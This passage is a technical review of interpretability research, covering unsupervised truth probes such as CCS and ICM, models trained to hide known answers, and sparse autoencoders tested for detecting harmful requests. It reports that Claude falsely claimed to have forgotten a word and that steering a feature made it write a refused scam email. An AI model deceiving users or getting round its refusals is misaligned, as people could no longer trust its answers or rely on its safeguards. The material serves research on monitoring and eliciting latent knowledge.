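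In practice nobody knows which distractions a dataset contains, so the method has to find the groups by itself. It averages the two activations in each contrast pair. The average keeps what the two texts share, such as the added word, and should cancel what differs between them, including which one is true. A clustering algorithm sorts these averages into groups, and the method then normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts within each group. After that, CCS or PCA runs as usual. On the language model Mistral-7B, the accuracies in per cent were:

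| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion stated | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Common misconceptions, Professor Smith prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words but did not reduce the effect of the prompt. The supervised probe scored 81% with or without the professor in the prompt, so the information was equally available in both cases, but the unsupervised probes scored at least ten points lower without him. Laurito and colleagues ran this test to show the limits of their method, which they say cannot distinguish what a model knows from what it simulates a character as knowing.

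Another weakness the paper acknowledges is the method's assumption that the average of a pair carries no information about the answer. If the clusters matched the right answers, the "positive" texts in each cluster would be all true or all false, and normalising would delete the feature that the probe is supposed to find.

Their work also weakens part of the case against CCS. The effect of Alice's stated opinion was smaller than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, the result with the anti-capitalist Alice did not replicate on any of three models, and most CCS probes stayed accurate.

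### Test models with planted errors

Standard benchmarks cannot show whether a probe works in the case that matters most, where a model represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. In December 2023 Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI published "quirky" models trained to do this, using 12 datasets on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and sentiment. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and to apply a fixed rule that was right only some of the time when it contained "Bob".

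The researchers could then train a probe on Alice's easy questions and test it on Bob's hard ones. In the middle layers, linear probes usually gave the correct answer regardless of what the model wrote. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. (If the AUROC were 0.90 for Alice and 0.30 for Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would mean reaching about 0.83 for Bob.) This is good evidence that a model can encode an answer it does not give. But training the probe required correct labels for easy questions, so the aim was more modest than doing without labels.

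VINC-S did poorly on the same models. Averaged over all layers, its best versions reached an AUROC of 0.648 when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. PCA reached 0.611, and the difference between the average activations for true and false statements gave 0.63. The negation rule, which was the whole rationale for CCS, lowered the scores. The variance term raised them, although the team had expected little from it because it seemed unprincipled. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". However, the probes read activations at a position the quirky models had not encountered in training.

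Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. Mallen's team tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without labelled examples of Bob, and reached an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score on that task just by checking for the word "Bob". When EleutherAI replaced the two names with two sets of names, and tested on names that were new to the detector, the original technique did much worse. The best new detector averaged 0.87, or 0.94 if it also had access to the unlabelled test data. EleutherAI also had to drop two of the 12 datasets because the models never learned to behave differently enough for Bob.

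Researchers still build and use such models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. *MechELK* (2026) uses the quirky models as one of its benchmarks.

### Labels that predict one another

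The third response came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Burns, the inventor of CCS, and Roger, one of its early critics, were both co-authors. ICM ignores activations. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a labelled dataset D the score is

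U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how confidently the model predicts each label yᵢ for its example xᵢ given the other labeled examples, and α sets the weight of this term. The contradictions are simple, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true.

Suppose there are four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. ICM gives a high score to labelling the claims that favour honesty and correct code true and the other two false, because the model assigns a high probability to correct code being harmless when honesty is labelled harmless. The opposite labelling is also free of contradictions, but the model assigns it a lower probability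 because it has learned what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore identify which group is "true", which the CCS loss cannot do.

Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a large dataset, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
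3. Fix any new contradictions and compute Δ, the change in the score.
4. Keep the new labels if Δ is positive. Otherwise keep them with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

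Accuracies in per cent, with the results of CCS on the same tasks, were:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels were correct for the first two tasks and were individual people's judgements for the third. ICM also guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The first announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that a chat assistant trained this way from a small Claude model outperformed one trained with human labels. In the later version of the paper, which used the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants performed equally well on average, but the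 unsupervised one was worse at maths and coding.

Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' finding that many features besides truth are logically consistent, but say that mutual predictability solves this problem. That seems too optimistic. If every label followed Alice's opinion, a model could predict each label from the others very well. The score favours whichever concept is easiest for the model to apply, so ICM finds the truth only if no other concept in the data is easier. Wen and colleagues themselves showed that ICM fails when the desired concept is not salient. When they defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

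Like CCS, ICM had not been compared with a strong baseline. In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, put a few examples with random labels in front of each question. This closed 53 to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. The randomly labelled examples still made the task and the answer format clear. Another simple method, which fed the model's own answers back as examples and removed contradictions, closed 83 to 100% of the gap.

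Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, and without correct labels nobody could know when to stop. They also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, so some information about the answers leaked into the method. This probably explains only part of the 90.9%, because Wen's team found that removing the check worsened the results only moderately. When the training set grew from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels added roughly ten points of accuracy, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

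### Harder tests in 2026

All these results came from convenient data, with equal numbers of true and false examples and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these properties. They compared direct questions, random-label prompts, repeated self-labelling, CCS, PCA and an "easy-to-hard" probe, which learns from labelled statements that one number is larger than another. Their setup favoured the probes, because it used the layer where CCS had done best on unmodified maths problems and used labels to pick the sign of each unsupervised probe.

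The first tests added misleading features to the data. In one dataset, a professor endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, and most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Odd punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, so the damage depended on how prominent the feature was to the model. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA in the professor test. Features that occurred naturally in the data were as harmful. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them more by whether they were left-wing than by whether they were correct.

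The second challenge was unbalanced data. If every training claim is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true, and normalising removes truth together with the word "Yes". CCS and PCA did much worse on maths problems in that case. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual or better when every claim was wrong, although by the same reasoning normalising should remove truth then too. A more realistic task was to recognise malicious computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

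The third dataset mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from the maths. A share of 50% means the scores were equally spread out for both kinds of question. No method without access to the correct labels reached 60%. Repeated self-labelling ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

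Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining many probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth, or by using easy labelled questions to steer an unsupervised method away from the wrong feature. Both approaches sometimes helped, but nobody could tell in advance when they would. A combination of PCA probes avoided the political distraction, but on news-site comments it still detected general toxicity when the question in the prompt was about sexual content. With the malicious commands, easy labels worked better alone than with unsupervised training.

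The study did not test ICM directly. It used repeated self-labelling as a substitute, because that takes much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Still, the main objection from 2023 now applies well beyond CCS, because methods that prompt a model without labels also tend to follow the most prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the answers to check them.

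### CCS as a way of auditing models

Some researchers continue to use CCS as a measuring instrument. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, published by the AI conference AAAI, applied it to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. One of their two new measures, the contradiction index, is

CI = p(safe, "Yes") · p(harmful, "Yes") + p(safe, "No") · p(harmful, "No")

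where each p is the CCS probe's output for a statement followed by "Yes" or "No". A low value means that the probe treats the two statements as opposites. The other measure, polar consistency, compares agreement with one statement to rejection of the other.

The main control used by Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On larger models this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, compared with 0.073 between two ways of phrasing the pairs, so the probe responds to negation and not merely to an extra word. They conclude that the measures reflect "truly encoded latent knowledge". They cite the objections of 2023, but their control does not address them, because a probe that detected what polite people would say could also pass it. Their main results include neither random probes nor a planted distraction such as Alice's opinion.

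The measures also inherit the symmetry of the CCS loss. In the paper's illustration, a model that believes the safe statements has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, while a model that believes the harmful ones has values of 0.003 and 0.20.

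## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and why hopes were high

CCS and its successors were designed to find one property, truth, but often found whatever was most prominent in the data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands or millions of patterns, called features, without targeting any particular property. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. If one represented deception, they could watch for it or turn it down.

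### Why neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by studying one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

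Superposition was the leading explanation, although some researchers later came to doubt it. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that stores each concept as a direction can use these extra directions, with some interference between concepts that stays small as long as few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier Anthropic study of tiny artificial networks, found that training can produce superposition when concepts are rare in the data. Its networks had both clear and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as real networks do, but the paper expresses much less confidence that its detailed geometric results would carry over.

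Bricken's team first tried to train models without superposition, but found that their neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can give the right answer a probability of 1 there and ⅓ in the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two of the four, the right answer always gets a probability of ½, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second neuron is harder to interpret but gives a lower loss, so training favours it. The team therefore left the models unchanged and decomposed their activations after training.

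### One activation as two dictionary items

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the features. For an activation x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and together the d's form the dictionary, which usually has many more items than the layer has neurons. The SAE learns the d's, W, b and c from a large collection of activations, without labels, by minimising

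loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its weight. Every d must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving all the f's and doubling all the d's, without changing the reconstruction.

Take a layer of three neurons with activation x = (2.5, 3.0, 1.5) on a citation in a Korean article, and let b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The dictionary includes "Korean text", d₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "academic citation", d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives f₁ = 3, f₂ = 2 and zero for everything else, then

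x̂ = 3 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.0, 1.6)

The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, for a total of 0.52. Describing the same activation neuron by neuron would have no reconstruction error, but the penalty would be 0.1 × (2.5 + 3.0 + 1.5) = 0.7, so training favors the two-item description. The second neuron contributes to both items, so anyone who watched it alone would see it respond to both Korean and citations.

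The penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. If an activation is exactly a times one dictionary item, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) fixed this by letting one part of the encoder decide which features are present and another decide how strongly, and penalising only the first. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest f's.

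### Naming and scoring the features

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have language models do it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure from OpenAI:

1. Run many short fragments of text through the model and record how active the feature is on each token (a word or piece of a word).
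2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments on which the feature is most active, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give a second language model only this explanation, and have it predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activity. The correlation is the feature's interpretability score.

Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, where the order is arbitrary. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than an uninformative explanation would score.

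A wrong explanation can also score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" gets a high score, because the score depends mostly on whether the explanation covers the cases where the feature is active, and much less on how many other cases it covers. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

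### The results of 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. By the automated score, early-layer features were far more interpretable than neurons, random directions or the output of two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last. Some features also affected the model's output in sensible ways. For example, removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

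In October 2023 Bricken's team decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded as selectively to Arabic script. One of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it responded to. The median feature scored 12, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable.

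The dictionary also contained features nobody had thought to look for. Three responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One of these responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Researchers could not have found this distinction with a probe unless they had first thought of it and collected examples.

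As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the result. They could make little sense of its features, except those for single tokens, so they concluded that the original features reflected what the model had learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later challenged this kind of evidence. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe many SAE features as substantially more specific than neurons.

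It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial chatbot. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning not active on any of 10 million tokens, but many of the rest were impressive. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

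Templeton and colleagues also found features for security holes in code, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Turning up a feature for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. In another test, a user told Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. Turning up a feature for internal conflict made it reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. These experiments are good evidence that the features influence behaviour, but they don't show that a feature for deception would be active whenever the model deceives someone. The researchers themselves cautioned that a model can know about lies without telling them.

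### The investment and the promise

Other companies were also investing heavily. In June 2024 Gao's team at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In August 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for every layer of two of Google's open models and some layers of a third. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training such a collection had limited research outside companies, and they hoped theirs would make ambitious safety research easier. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google released a successor in 2025 that covers all the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

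Researchers' hopes for this work varied in ambition. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic described "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". OpenAI hoped, in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), to use features to monitor and steer models in the short term, and one day to give "strong assurances about their behavior". The most ambitious idea was "enumerative safety", which Cunningham and colleagues called a dream. Researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computation in terms of them, and so guarantee that it would not do anything dangerous, such as deceive people.

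Enumerative safety requires a complete set of features, not just the few reliable ones that monitoring needs, and the early dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The Anthropic team estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live features, and thought a complete set might require more computing power than training the model.

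### How researchers measured progress

No list of a model's true features exists to check a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. In practice researchers relied on two. L0 is the average number of features active at once, and lower is sparser. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations:

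loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with activations set to zero − original loss)

In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, inserting an SAE raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activations to zero raised it to more than 10. The SAE therefore recovered about 97.5% of the loss. This score looks excellent mainly because the baseline is a model that has stopped working. It also depends on which activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported only 79% for their one-layer model, but the two percentages are not comparable because they removed just one part of the model, which does less damage. They advised taking their figure "with a significant grain of salt".

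A useless dictionary can do well on both measures. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE so large that it has a separate item for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but would explain nothing. Less extreme improvements on these measures can also fail to make features easier to interpret. The gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed half as many active features for the same quality of reconstruction. But when people rated the features blind, on a scale from 0 to 2, the gated ones scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could have been chance. Anthropic's researchers tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the measurements but made the features harder to interpret.

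For monitoring, the most important gap in the evidence was sensitivity, or how often a feature is active when its concept is present. Templeton's team mostly tested whether the concept is present when the feature is active, because sensitivity was harder to measure. A deception feature could therefore pass their test perfectly and still be inactive in most cases of deception.

### The warning of July 2024

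In July 2024 an interpretability researcher warned on an alignment research forum that SAEs reconstructed activations much worse than most people outside the field realised. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of most of that compute. The researcher estimated that inserting a typical SAE into one layer left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, or even less. Tracing a computation through several layers of a model would require several SAEs and might worsen its predictions further.

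The best result the researcher knew of was OpenAI's. Its 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI had published both numbers a month earlier and had included the compute comparison in its announcement.

The replies mostly accepted the point. One commenter asked how it could be true when papers reported recovering more than 90%, and others explained the comparison with zeroed activations. Another agreed that compute was the better measure, but also wanted researchers to judge whether people could explain each feature accurately. A practical objection was that converting a loss into an amount of compute requires knowing how that family of models improves with training, which outsiders often don't know.

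A more substantial defence, from a related discussion, was that an SAE needs to explain only the behaviour under study, so its performance on all kinds of text doesn't matter. That is reasonable for common concepts but less reassuring for rare ones, which the dictionaries were most likely to miss, and it doesn't help enumerative safety. One commenter guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the lost performance and proposed judging them by how much they helped with practical tasks, as researchers later did.

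## Sparse autoencoders tested against simple and random baselines

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope seven months earlier, reported on whether SAEs were useful outside interpretability research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deceptive models, they should already let researchers do something new. The team wanted a task that people cared about, that had measurable results, and that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

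### Google DeepMind's test

A jailbreak is text added to a request to get around a model's refusals. The probes had to recognise from the model's activations whether a user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak had disguised the request or got the model to comply. The team expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data more easily than a probe limited to a few SAE features. If those features match relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, the SAE probe should still work when the style of the prompts changes.

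The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind. They also tested the probes out of distribution on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature was much worse and could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on the new prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

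One possible explanation was that the team had trained the SAEs on the chat model's activations for ordinary text formatted as user prompts, rather than for real conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as the further training.

The team also measured how much information the SAEs lose. It trained a linear probe on each SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe can draw on all the features at once, so its errors can't come from a limit on their number. The AUROC fell by these amounts:

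| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss on familiar prompts was negligible. Out of distribution, a drop of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time instead of about 0.1%.

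No SAE could have clearly beaten a linear probe that already scored 0.999, but the team would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close using a different approach. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs because the researchers had used them to clean the data. In an early version, one of the most useful SAE features responded to question marks, which exposed a flaw in the training data: some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned such differences and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

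### Why the team changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction. They lowered the priority of SAE research because other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models, removing knowledge from them, and probing under other difficult conditions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had just reported the same result for detecting deception. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or artificial tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

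The researchers now considered SAEs unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets. They thought further SAE research was worthwhile if it studied the method's weaknesses instead of trying to improve reconstruction.

The team was less certain why the SAEs had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case it would be hard to isolate even with a perfect SAE. Or the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant concepts, so limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't favor the relevant ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. It added that one failure may only mean that the task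 didn't suit SAEs, and that one success may not carry over to other tasks.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the task was badly chosen. He argued that a probe using only a few of an SAE's concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts with nothing missing. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. If they don't, that is a reason to expect less from interpretability in general.

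One of the DeepMind researchers answered that anyone who justifies SAEs on practical grounds should want them to work on tasks like this one. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but such a wide gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter replied that an SAE might correctly find the model's own version of "harmful intent" and still do badly on labels that follow the human version. The commenter compared this to a general who needs to understand his foreign recruits' idea of honour, which differs subtly from his own, to predict what they will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

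Marks's objection holds for the probes limited to a few features, but not for the reconstruction experiment. A complete decomposition would have preserved the information that the linear probe used, and these SAEs lost some of it. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs specifically.

### Probing 113 datasets

A month before DeepMind's report, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including the ordinary linear probe, trained on the raw activations.

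The project had looked like a success at first. "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", an early account by its two lead authors, reported that on about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training examples deliberately mislabeled, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets. The lead authors concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

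They later added a note to the post that their results had become "substantially more negative". *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up by Subhash and Josh, describes how several promising results disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". One problem was that they had used the test scores to pick the best method for each dataset. Suppose two probes both have a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance moves each measured score up or down by 0.02. The higher of the two scores will be 0.82 in three cases out of four and 0.78 in the other, for an average of 0.81. Including the second probe therefore seems to raise the score by 0.01, even though it is no better than the first. In practice nobody can choose this way, because the test answers aren't known in advance.

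The full paper used a stricter procedure. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best score on separate validation data, then measured it on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plentiful training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when one answer was rare. Validation scores are misleading when labels are wrong or data is unfamiliar, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with the ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on unfamiliar data.

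A feature that seemed to represent the phrase "living room" in general failed on unfamiliar data. It recognised the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

Marks had said that a fairer test would let people choose which features to keep based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on three tasks, using an AI model to rank eight features by the relevance of their descriptions. Dropping the less relevant features raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the probes' performance when the data changed. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but the results give little reason to think that human selection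 would have reversed the main finding.

SAEs seemed more useful for finding faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the feature that best told them apart responded mainly to punctuation, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, another feature seemed to identify ungrammatical sentences that had the wrong label. The researchers later found that an ordinary linear probe exposed both problems. The grammar feature beat the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole dataset, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Subhash and Josh still thought that SAEs made such problems easier to notice, partly because websites already offered descriptions of the features.

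The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, which is a proxy for usefulness, but probes built on them were not significantly better.

One commenter on the follow-up post argued, like Marks, that an ideal SAE might fail these tests too. The commenter also pointed out that every task used the same layer of the model, which the researchers had chosen because the baselines did best there. At another layer, the model might represent some concepts with fewer features. A reply accepted that the choice of layer somewhat favoured the baselines but doubted that it made much difference.

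### The gain from pooling over a prompt

These results conflicted with Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (October 2024), which reported a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting dangerous biology questions. Anthropic had asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. One difference was that Anthropic's probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling), while Kantamneni's team used only the last token, so a dangerous phrase early in a prompt could have more influence on Anthropic's probes.

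When Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Anthropic had pooled its baseline too, by taking the maximum of each activation dimension separately. That works poorly because a single dimension seldom represents one concept.

A better baseline learns which tokens to use. It has two lists of weights, q and v. For the activations xₜ at each token t, it computes

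score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

The weights q determine how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe detects there. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%. The last-token test therefore did understate what SAE probes could do, as the pooling argument holds, but more than half of the extra wins disappeared when the baseline could also use the whole prompt. DeepMind's team had also tried max-pooling, which made little difference on harmful requests.

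### Steering models with features

SAEs attracted much of their early attention through steering, or changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it writes. In its demonstration with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic did not compare steering with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) compared SAEs with prompting and several other methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

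Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An AI judge gave every answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and writing fluently (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets zero. This penalises methods that insert the concept but ruin the text. A second test measured how well each method detected whether a text contained the concept. The researchers took their 500 concepts for each setting from lists of SAE feature descriptions, which should have favoured SAEs. The average results were:

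| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
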